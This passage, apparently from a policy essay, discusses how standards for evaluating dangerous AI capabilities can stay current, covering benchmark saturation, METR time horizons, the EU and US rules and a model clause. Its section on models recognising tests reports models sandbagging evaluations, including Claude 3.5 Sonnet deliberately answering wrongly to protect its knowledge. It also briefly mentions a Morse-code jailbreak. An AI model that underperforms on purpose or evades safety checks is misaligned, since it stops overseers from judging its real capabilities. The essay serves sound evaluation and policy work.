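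The newest draft is also the most relevant to dangerous capabilities. On 24 November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) requested comments by 22 February 2027 on NIST SP 2400-801, the agency's first draft on uplift studies. "SI" stands for super intelligence. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to use that term instead of AI. Some agencies still haven't switched.

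The new name slightly complicates citing these documents, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses people at nearly everything, while NIST now uses it for ordinary AI models as well. NIST's centre for this work has also been renamed, from the AI Safety Institute to CAISI in June 2025 and more recently to CAISSI. A contract that cites both the January and the November drafts will need to explain that "AI" and "SI" mean the same thing.

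### Reporting rules and formal standards

Other groups have focused on what testers disclose and how independent they are. McCaslin and colleagues (2025) proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting evaluations in the documents that developers publish with new models. The first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks. Developers who follow it explain how a test relates to a threat, how they elicited the model's abilities, how people performed on the same test, and what result would have changed their conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, universities, campaign groups and AI companies, and supplied a three-page template.

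STREAM should outlast any particular benchmark because its questions also apply to the next one. But a developer could fully answer all of them about a test that was far too easy.

AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent testing organisations, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and openness when testers work with developers. These conditions address the weakness Anderson found in the Common Criteria, where vendors could look for an undemanding laboratory. The forum cannot make developers accept them, though, so AEF-1 is most useful to testers who can afford to turn down work.

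The formal standards bodies have mostly worked on problems other than testing for dangerous capabilities. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage AI, much as other ISO standards set out how factories should manage quality. A certificate shows that a company has procedures, but not whether one of its models can help design a weapon. ISO and IEC are also writing a series on testing AI, numbered 42119, whose second part gives a general overview.

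In Europe, CEN and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical standards, are writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. The European Commission requested them in 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The committees missed it. In October 2025 they adopted special measures to speed up the work, and in November the Commission proposed delaying the rules that depended on the standards. These standards cover sensitive uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants, and were never intended to test for dangerous capabilities. But their delay shows how long formal standard-setting can take, even with a legal deadline and strong political pressure.

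### What the laws require

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This wording works like an undated reference to a standard that does not exist yet. It cannot go out of date the way a citation of WCAG 2.0 can, but somebody has to decide what the state of the art is.

For now, that job is done mainly through a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Developers that sign the code can use it to show compliance until a formal European standard is available, and those that do not sign must show compliance another way. The code's safety chapter covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. Evaluations must be valid inside and outside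 the test setting and reproducible by others. Elicitation must be at least state of the art and reduce the chance that the model hides its abilities.

The code requires developers to review or update their safety documents unusually often. A developer must reassess its safety framework at least every 12 months. It must also normally update its report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, and certain events can trigger an earlier update. For the code itself, the AI Act only requires the EU's AI Office to encourage revision "as appropriate".

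American states rely more on developers' own plans. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and what thresholds they use. They must review it at least once a year, and publish and explain any important change within 30 days. Before releasing a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law does not name any tests, but developers must describe how they use national and international standards, so better standards could raise expectations without a new law.

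New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and borrows much of California's approach, including published safety frameworks. Illinois's new law goes further and will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The value of these audits will depend largely on whether auditors judge the quality of a company's tests or only check that it ran the ones it promised.

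### Compute thresholds

Regulators also need to decide which models these duties cover, and most have based this on the amount of computation used in training. The AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's law sets the threshold at 10^26, the same figure as in a 2023 American executive order that President Trump later revoked.

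For a typical language model, engineers estimate the total as:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

*N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25. Meta released it for anyone to download in July 2024, so a freely available model already exceeded the European threshold when the AI Act entered into force about a week later.

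A compute threshold can also be too high. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months. If that rate continued, a developer in December 2026 could match a model that was exactly at the threshold in August 2024 with less than a tenth of the computation. Training compute also leaves out the computing power a model uses while answering, which can improve its results considerably. The American limits on supercomputers had a similar problem, because the rating was a poor measure of what buyers could do with several cheaper machines.

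The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. The Commission can do so by delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, or six if they ask for more time. This makes the threshold easier to correct than the MTOPS rating, which a 1997 American law specified by name. The Commission can also use other evidence to designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses no such risk.

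California's process is slower. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

### How quickly models outgrow a test

A benchmark is *saturated* when models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them or rule out dangerous capabilities. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 language-model benchmarks, found that nearly half were saturated, and that older ones were more likely to be. Benchmarks written by experts lasted longer than those written by ordinary online workers, but keeping the questions secret made no measurable difference.

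The last result is surprising because secrecy is a common remedy for cheating. PYMNTS reports that NIST has started an evaluation programme that uses test data developers have not seen, beginning with models that handle both pictures and text. Unseen data should stop a model from passing by memorising the answers. But the model can still learn the subject, and that seems to be why most tests stop being useful.

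Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, shows how quickly a test can stop being useful. When it came out in August 2024, the best model solved 17.5% of the tasks without help. In February 2026, the safety report for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, called a system card, gave a score of about 100% and described all the company's current cyber tests as saturated. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic allowed 30 attempts at each task. Even so, after 18 months Anthropic could not use the test to judge whether its next model would be more dangerous.

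A biology test can lose part of its purpose long before it saturates. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025, has 322 difficult questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. Models still had plenty of room to improve, so evaluators could use the test to tell which of two models knew more. But from the day it was published, they could not use it to rule out that the best models knew as much as an expert.

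A low score is more informative than a high one, provided the testers tried hard to elicit the model's best performance. A model that fails easy questions about viruses probably can't guide anyone through the hard parts of working with them. A high score doesn't show whether a person could turn the model's advice into something that works, so researchers have to test that by observing people as they try.

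### A laboratory trial with models from mid-2025

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The participants attempted real laboratory tasks that together resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic code. The investigators registered their plan in advance and did not know which group each participant was in.

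In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, although chance could explain a gap of that size. The pooled estimate across all the tasks is that AI multiplied the success rate by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

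These results are only somewhat reassuring about the models in the study. The completion rates correspond to four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial would probably have missed a real doubling of the rate. But the trial clearly shows that a model's high score on written questions need not translate into success in the lab, which no benchmark could have shown.

The trial ran from June to August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026. By then developers had released several stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 that same month. The results therefore described the previous generation of models from the start, a problem that buyers of Orange Book systems also faced. The delay was not excessive for a careful experiment of this kind, since participants needed weeks in a laboratory and the researchers then had to analyse and write up the results. A standard could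 shorten the writing but not the time cells take to grow.

### The pace of improvement

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. Its researchers time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but seven weeks later that forecast already looked much too low.

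METR's measurements were also becoming less precise. Few of its tasks were long enough to challenge Opus 4.6, so the 95% confidence interval around the model's 12-hour time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that capabilities were also "getting harder to measure". Their update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that needs judgement.

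In one of the new tasks, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. If AI could write good tests, developers could replace saturated ones almost as fast as new models appeared, which would help standards keep up. For now, people still have to do most of this work.

Estimates of the rate differ. Cotra gives a little under two doublings a year for 2019 to 2025, which is close to METR's original figure of one every seven months. Newsroom America gives one every four months, which fits more recent models better. The table sets both rates against the time that some standards procedures take:

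| Procedure | Growth if horizons double every 7 months | Growth if they double every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's 90-day comment period on uplift studies | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| ISO's minimum of 20 weeks of voting | 1.6 times | 2.2 times |
| A yearly review of a safety framework | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| ISO's normal limit of 36 months for a project | 35 times | 512 times |

The last row assumes that a trend will continue for three years, which is not certain. Progress may also speed up. Earlier in November, METR estimated in a heavily redacted study that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

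Two recent reanalyses suggest that the trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A regulator would need to know this before setting a time horizon in a rule.

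AI progress in software is also a poor guide to AI progress in laboratory biology. Models improve fastest at tasks a computer can check automatically, which include much of hacking but not growing a virus. A single review interval for all dangerous capabilities would probably be too long for cyber tests or needlessly short for some biological ones.

### Models that recognise a test

A manufacturer has to design a car to pass an emissions test and then pollute on the road, but an AI model may detect on its own that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models which of 1,000 prompts and conversations, drawn from 61 sources, came from tests and which came from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a group of people scored 0.92. Models were better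 at recognising tests that involved agent tasks.

A model that recognizes a test gets too low a capability score only if it then holds back. In 2024 van der Weij and colleagues instructed several models to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did so while keeping their scores on harmless ones. There is less evidence that models hold back without being told to. In December 2024 Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, let Claude 3.5 Sonnet read that a high arithmetic score would cause its developers to remove some of its knowledge. The model then deliberately gave wrong answers in some trials, even though nobody had told it to protect its abilities.

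These experiments weaken the strongest evidence that capability tests can offer, a low score after serious elicitation. However, they used artificial situations and models that are now old, and they do not show that any developer has released a dangerous model because it faked a low score. Testers can respond by making tests look more like real use, or by retraining a copy of the model to try its best. Both methods make testing slower and more expensive, and an inspector who checks only the score could not tell whether testers had used either.

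### Authority without the usual process

The researchers Abdu and Jacobs object that AI evaluations are treated as standards without going through the process that gives standards their authority. A benchmark can become popular without the consensus or official approval that a formal standard needs. A few researchers write it, developers start reporting their scores, and soon a company can cite a result as if the whole field had agreed on what it means.

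The objection is strongest where a score affects people who had no say in the test. Choosing a threshold for biological risk means deciding how much danger the public should accept in return for a useful product. Virologists can explain what a score implies about a model's knowledge, but their expertise is not enough to determine how much danger is acceptable. At present the developer usually chooses the threshold, runs the test and decides how to act on the result.

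Defenders of current practice can reply that formal bodies work slowly. If Hong and colleagues had waited for an agreed method of running uplift trials, there would have been no large laboratory trial in 2026. Due process also does not guarantee a good standard, as OSI and XHTML 2 showed. Most of the documents described here also make fairly modest claims about their status. NIST calls its guidelines voluntary and preliminary, and the Network published its open questions alongside the points its members agreed on.

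These replies justify using informal tests, but not treating them as settled. NIST has moved partway towards a proper process by inviting comments, and the Princeton researchers responded by asking for substantial changes. But when NIST opened the benchmark draft for comment, it said it did not plan to publish the responses. Outsiders therefore cannot easily see who objected, or whether NIST had a good reason for rejecting their proposals. By contrast, people who disagreed with NIST's choice of AES could check its reasoning.

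## How well each design choice fits dangerous-capability evaluations

Most of the design choices that helped older standards age well can also help standards for dangerous-capability evaluations, but updates have to come much faster. W3C could leave its accessibility criteria unchanged for a decade. If a committee fixed a list of AI tests for that long, advances in models would make most of the tests obsolete within a year or two.

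### How long a test lasts

A test's headroom is the gap between what current models can do and the most that the test can measure. On a time-horizon scale it is a ratio. If the best model can manage tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, and the longest tasks in the test take 96 hours, the headroom factor *h* is 8. If capability doubles every *d* months, the test lasts for this many months:

*L* = *d* × log₂(*h*)

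The logarithm counts the doublings. A factor of 8 is three doublings, so at four months each the test lasts 12 months. The four-month rate also appears in a report on insuring AI agents by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. The table compares it with METR's original rate of seven months:

| Headroom factor | Life if capability doubles every 4 months | Life if it doubles every 7 months |
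|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 months | 21 months |
| 64 | 24 months | 42 months |
| 512 | 36 months | 63 months |

At the faster rate, a test needs eight times as much headroom for each extra year it is to last. If a committee chose a test with eightfold headroom at the start of a three-year project, it would publish the test two years after models had outgrown it. A test would need headroom of a factor of 32,768 to last from publication to a five-year review. If the horizon started at 12 hours, the longest tasks in that test would take a person nearly 200 working years.

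The formula is only a rough guide because it needs a scale on which doubling is meaningful. Percentage scores don't provide one, since a model that goes from 40% to 80% on a virology test has not necessarily become twice as useful to anybody. Task length is a better scale, but Fithian found that equal multiples of task length are not equally hard for AI.

Errors in the inputs also change a test's estimated life. Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon has a wide confidence interval, so a test with a 96-hour ceiling could have lasted anywhere from two to 17 months. The estimated doubling time depends on the tasks used. When METR changed its task set in January 2026, its estimate for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). That change shortens the estimated life of a test with a headroom factor of 8 by more than three months.

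Tests become less reliable before models reach the maximum score. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that results become more sensitive to the analyst's choices as a set of tasks saturates. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks METR then used. A model with a 12-hour horizon was less than two months of progress away from that limit.

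A test may also stop being useful to a regulator sooner than the formula suggests. The formula gives the time until a test stops separating models, but a regulator usually wants to know whether a model is still below a danger threshold. If the threshold in the example were 24 hours, the test could reassure the regulator for only four months, although it would keep ranking models for another eight.

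One response is to start with much harder tests. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends new benchmarks on which the best current models score between 0.1% and 10%, and describes one on which they score 80% at launch as already obsolete. Ofir Press, who created a well-known programming benchmark, suggests questions so hard that models could improve threefold and still score zero.

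Hard tests stay useful longer, but if every model fails, nobody can tell whether the models lack the skill or the test is broken, so a hard test needs some easier tasks too. Long tasks are also expensive to prepare. In January 2026, METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

### Linking one version of a test to the next

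Versioning suits these evaluations well, provided that each new version overlaps with the old one. In an overlap run, testers give both versions to the same models. The scores here are invented:

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% |
| B | 60% | 20% |
| C | 80% | 40% |
| D | 95% | 70% |

Suppose a developer must add safeguards to any model that scores above 60% on the old test. Based on Model B's results, that threshold is equivalent to 20% on the new test. The developer runs only the new test on a later model, E, which scores 30%. That is halfway between B's and C's scores, so E would probably have scored about 70% on the old test and needs the safeguards.

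The conversion works only if both versions measure the same skill. If C's developer had trained it heavily on the kind of question in the old test, C's results would distort the conversion for every later model. Using models from several developers reduces this risk.

In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set from 170 tasks to 228 and did an overlap run, re-scoring 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It left out some of the others because they were no longer publicly available. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the time horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Most of the new estimates were within the old margins of error, but if a law had set a threshold of three hours, GPT-5 would have crossed it without any change to the model.

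Because METR had switched to different testing software at the same time, it ran several models with both programs and found that the software explained only a small part of the change. A standard could require this kind of check and require developers to keep older models available to testers. Whoever changes the test should also convert the threshold and publish the calculation.

Overlap runs also depend on models not having learned the questions. Keeping the questions secret helps, and in biology it also avoids publishing details that might help someone do harm. But outsiders then cannot check the answers. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* found that secrecy did not delay saturation, but this is weak evidence because only four of its 60 benchmarks were private. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) still recommends secret test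 sets with strict access controls, along with benchmarks that add new questions every month.

A reasonable compromise would be to keep the current questions secret, let a few vetted outsiders inspect them, and publish the harmless ones once the test is retired. Reusing some secret questions in the next version could help make scores comparable between the two.

Somebody also has to decide when a version should retire. San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, propose seven grounds:

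| Ground | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|
| Saturation | Scores are close to the maximum |
| Contamination | Models have memorised questions or answers |
| Statistical bias | A model can do well by favouring the most common answer |
| Annotation errors | Too many of the official answers are wrong |
| Task obsolescence | The task no longer matters, or models have effectively solved it |
| Invalidated assumptions | The test simplifies the real task in a way that no longer makes sense |
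| Semantic drift | Words or labels have changed their meaning |

Annotation errors are a particular worry for biology. San Joaquin and colleagues cite a review of MMLU, a widely used general-knowledge benchmark, that found errors in 57% of the virology questions it examined, compared with about 6.5% across the whole benchmark.

Maintainers can often repair part of a benchmark to deal with leaked questions or an unbalanced set of answers, but if the task is obsolete, they usually have to retire the whole benchmark. In either case, San Joaquin and colleagues want a public report that gives the reasons, the timetable, any replacement and advice on how to read past results. They deliberately set no numerical limits and compare their criteria to case law, which develops with experience.

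They also argue that AI companies are slow to abandon benchmarks that make their models look good. On tests of dangerous capabilities, a company looks good when its model scores low, so it has little reason to complain about a test that fails to bring out a model's abilities. The list therefore needs an eighth ground: a test should be retired, or at least repaired, if it missed an ability that people later found in a model.

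### Stating what a test must be able to detect

A prescriptive clause might read "Run benchmark X and report the score." A performance-based clause might read "Show that the test would detect capability Y, at elicitation effort Z, in a model that has it." The second clause can still apply after benchmark X is out of date. Under it, a low score counts as evidence that a model lacks Y only if a model with Y would have scored higher.

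Testers can use a known-positive check to show that a test detects a capability when it is present. Medical laboratories do this when they run a sample known to contain a virus alongside their patients' samples. AI testers could give the test to human experts, or train a copy of the model in the relevant skill and see whether its score rises. They could also train a copy to hide the skill and ask a separate team to bring it out. For biological weapons, they should use a harmless skill of similar difficulty, because creating a dangerous model just to check a test would be reckless.

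A few successful checks prove less than they seem to. If a test detects the skill in all of *n* independent cases, testers can be 95% confident that it misses less than this share of such cases:

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With 20 cases the limit is about 14%. Getting it below 5% takes 59 cases, and testers are unlikely to have 59 truly different models with a rare skill. Variants of one model would mostly repeat the same evidence.

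The standard also has to define elicitation effort, which could include staff time, computing power, the number of attempts, the tools available, and whether testers could retrain the model or use a version without safeguards. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that outside testers who get three weeks or less usually lack time to design new methods or repeat failed tests, so their elicitation can be shallow. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, criticise Meta for testing whether Llama 3 would agree to harmful requests without considering that users can cheaply remove its safeguards by fine-tuning. A fixed number of hours would go out of date as tools improve, so the main text should refer to the resources a capable attacker could plausibly use and leave the figures to an annex.

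Even a thorough test cannot prove that a model is harmless. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. It cites a model that gave bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, a flaw researchers discovered only after the model's release. A standard should therefore require testers to state how likely their tests are to detect a capability, since no tester could honestly claim certainty.

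Critics can fairly object that such an abstract text gives too little guidance. A small company might not know where to start, and two auditors might disagree about whether it had met the standard, much as experienced evaluators disagreed about WCAG. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, interviewed 50 experts on AI standards and concluded that formal standards for advanced AI need more detailed specifications underneath them. They studied fairness in language models and warn against generalising too far, but methods for testing dangerous capabilities are at least as unsettled. The practical answer is to publish a separate list of accepted methods and known-positive checks, as W3C did with its techniques.

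### Letting methods, results and thresholds expire

A sunset clause for evaluations has to treat the method, the result and the threshold separately, because they go out of date for different reasons. The periods in this table are illustrative:

| What expires | Example | By date | By event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | A set of practice hacking tasks | 12 months after listing | Models saturate it, or it misses a known positive |
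| Result | A model's score of 22% | 6 months after testing | The developer changes the model, or elicitation improves |
| Threshold | Safeguards required above 40% | Yearly review, no automatic expiry | New evidence links scores to harm differently |

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, make the fullest proposal for how long people can rely on an assessment's conclusions. They warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing models and the software around them. They therefore propose that each certificate name the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers get access. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would be downgraded automatically or flagged until somebody had reviewed it.

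Auditors would examine a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, and review new models and serious incidents as they occur. Software would constantly monitor the model's behaviour for changes. But Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet agreed how large a change in capability should trigger a new certificate. If every small update did, evaluators would face a queue like the one in NIST's encryption programme. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) predicts that findings will go out of date faster than a company's own auditors can revisit them.

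Expiry dates catch gradual changes that nobody reports. For example, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state, every three months or on "another reasonable schedule", a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. That exception lets a developer argue for a longer interval.

A test result can also go out of date when the model has not changed. If somebody invents a better way to give a model tools, last year's score may understate what it can do. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can test it again and add safeguards, but if people have already downloaded the model, the developer can only retest it and warn them. Evaluations of downloadable models should therefore leave a safety margin for later improvements in elicitation.

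Saturation looks like an ideal event to trigger expiry because anyone with the scores can calculate it. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* offers an index that compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the uncertainty in that gap:

*S* = exp(−(gap / uncertainty)²)

A value near 1 means the test cannot distinguish the leading models. If the best model gets 90% of 400 questions right and the fifth-best gets 86%, the index gives 0.86, or "high" saturation. This is because, by default, it uses the square root of the number of questions, 20 instead of 400, so that very large benchmarks do not automatically appear unsaturated. If all 400 questions count, the same scores give 0.05, or "low".

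When the researchers made this change across their sample, only about 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. Most moved only to a neighbouring category, though, and the ranking hardly changed. The index can help a maintainer decide which tests to examine first, but using it as a legal trigger would lead to long disputes about the formula. The index can also be high when every model fails a test, and a dangerous-capability test may still be useful then. The rule should name someone to decide whether a test has saturated and set a deadline for the decision. W3C's temporary accessibility rules outlived their purpose because nobody was responsible for deciding when they were no longer needed.

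The greatest danger of a sunset clause is that a method lapses before its replacement is ready. If the duty to test lapsed with it, a missed deadline would leave no rule. If releases had to stop instead, the maintainers would face heavy pressure to renew the old method every time, as surely would have happened with DES. A better default is to keep the duty to detect the capability in force and require the developer to justify its own method. This is more work than using a listed method, so developers would have a reason to help finish the replacement.

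Thresholds should not lapse automatically, because a test result has no consequences without a threshold. They may still need frequent review. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) suggests updating the limits on training cost and computing power quarterly or twice a year.

### Removing the easy options

Attackers exploited old ciphers because phones and browsers still accepted them. With evaluations, the developer itself may choose the weak option. Suppose a standard permits three tests for the same capability, which detect it 90%, 70% and 50% of the time. If a developer may pick any one of them, the standard guarantees only a 50% chance of detection. A developer might pick the weakest test without any dishonest intent, because it is the cheapest or the most familiar.

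If the developer must run all three, and a positive result on any of them counts, the chance of detection rises to 98.5%:

1 − (0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.985

This assumes that the tests make unrelated mistakes. Real tests often miss the same dangerous capabilities, so the benefit would be smaller. False alarms also add up. If each test wrongly flags 5% of safe models, about 14% of safe models will fail at least one. A positive result should therefore lead first to closer examination, not to an automatic ban.

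Casper and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the rules that decide which models need oversight. They recommend separate thresholds for development cost and computing power, with either one enough to trigger oversight. With only one threshold, a developer could stay under it by shifting its spending, for example between machine-generated training data, which is cheap but takes a lot of computing, and data written by people, which is expensive but takes almost none.

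A new version of a test should replace the old one on a fixed date, after the overlap run. Researchers can keep using the old version, but developers should not be able to rely on it for a release. Developers still need a way to use better methods that are not on the list. The standard can allow a substitute if they show, with known-positive checks, that it is at least as sensitive as the listed test.

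### Who should maintain the standard

Formal standards bodies are too slow to maintain the list of tests. They have faster procedures, but Roberts and Ziosi warn that these involve less scrutiny, which makes it easier for companies to control the result. Wider participation can also slow the work, because newcomers reopen questions that were nearly settled. Roberts and Ziosi suggest that formal bodies write general rules on well-established problems and leave detailed specifications to more agile groups, such as government AI institutes and industry consortia.

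HTML's editors update the standard quickly because they work closely with the companies that build browsers. The same arrangement would be a mistake for dangerous-capability evaluations, because if a new test needed the support of two leading AI developers, the companies being tested could block it.

Paskov and colleagues propose a dedicated taskforce within the bodies set up by the EU's AI Act. It would publish updated evaluation standards about every 12 months, or sooner after a "qualified alert", the formal warning that the Act's scientific panel can issue. It would also approve outside evaluators and audit test methods and results. The taskforce could be part of the scientific panel, whose members must be independent of industry, or of the Act's advisory forum, which allows industry members and has closer links to CEN. The panel looks like the better choice, since the taskforce could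 still ask companies for advice.

An annual update alone would be too slow at the current pace, so a lot would depend on how readily the panel issued alerts. Paskov and colleagues acknowledge other ways the taskforce could fail. It might be unable to match industry salaries or get stuck in its own procedures. Its standards could also create a false sense of security, because it would be hard to tell whether they were working.

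The cost of compliance could drive away small evaluators when the field needs more of them. A large testing firm can employ someone to handle the paperwork, but a university group may stop offering evaluations. The taskforce could reduce this burden by supplying free testing software and computing power along with the standard. Paskov and colleagues suggest sharing infrastructure in this way, along with software that lets one organisation easily run another's tests.

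Large technology companies and testing firms could both capture the standards process. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees contrasted people whom large technology companies pay to work on standards for 80 hours a week with civil society experts who struggle to find five. Testing firms also have a commercial interest in standards. Three employees of Irregular, a company that tests AI models, co-wrote *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The paper discloses that several of its recommendations, including more security standards, could expand the market for Irregular's services. RAND, the research organisation that managed the review, showed this disclosure to the independent reviewers and asked them to look for bias.

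Disclosure is useful but does not remove conflicts of interest, and there are too few experts to exclude everyone with a connection to the industry. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to avoid depending on any single client. Other professions often limit one client's share of a firm's fees to 10% or 15%, which would be hard to meet with only a handful of leading AI developers. Brundage and colleagues also recommend urgent research into ways of paying auditors that do not depend on the company under audit, and a non-profit body to oversee auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. Several of these researchers work for organisations that already assess AI models, so they have a stake too.

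Insurers are a possible alternative because they lose money when a test is too lenient. Trout and colleagues point out that insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity, and suggest using evaluation scores to price AI insurance. But they expect the most extreme risks, such as biological weapons, to need purpose-built institutions and government support. Ordinary insurers would therefore have the least money at stake in the dangers that matter most here.

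A small public body with its own technical staff looks best suited to maintain the standards. Developers and testing firms should be able to comment on its proposals but not vote on them. Companies also need protection from wrong decisions, which could delay a product or damage a testing firm's reputation. San Joaquin and colleagues recommend a formal appeal with a named contact, a timetable and a board of independent experts. In an emergency, the body could act first and hear objections afterwards, as long as its decision expired quickly unless confirmed.

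### A model clause

The clause below combines a stable objective with an annex that the maintainer can change. The law would have to cite the annex without a date and give the maintainer explicit power to issue new editions. "Capability Y" might be the ability to guide a novice through the steps where attempts to make a dangerous virus usually fail.

1. Objective. Before releasing a model, the developer shall show that its evaluation would detect capability Y in a model that has it, with the probability and at the elicitation effort stated in the Annex.
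2. Dated annex. The Annex lists methods, known-positive checks and thresholds. The edition in force on the first day of testing applies. The developer shall use every method listed for capability Y, or a substitute that it has shown to be at least as sensitive. The maintainer shall list a new method only after two independent teams have obtained consistent results with it.
3. Expiry. A method lapses 12 months after its listing, or earlier if the maintainer finds that models have saturated it or that it has missed a known positive. A result lapses six months after testing, or when the developer makes a change that the Annex defines as material. The developer shall then repeat the evaluation if it still offers the model. Thresholds remain in force until the maintainer replaces them. If no listed method remains, paragraph 1 still applies, and the developer shall justify its own method to the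 maintainer before release.
4. Emergency amendment. The maintainer may amend the Annex with immediate effect if it publishes its reasons. The amendment lapses after 90 days unless the maintainer confirms it after public comment. Any developer or evaluator affected may appeal to an independent panel, which shall decide within 30 days.
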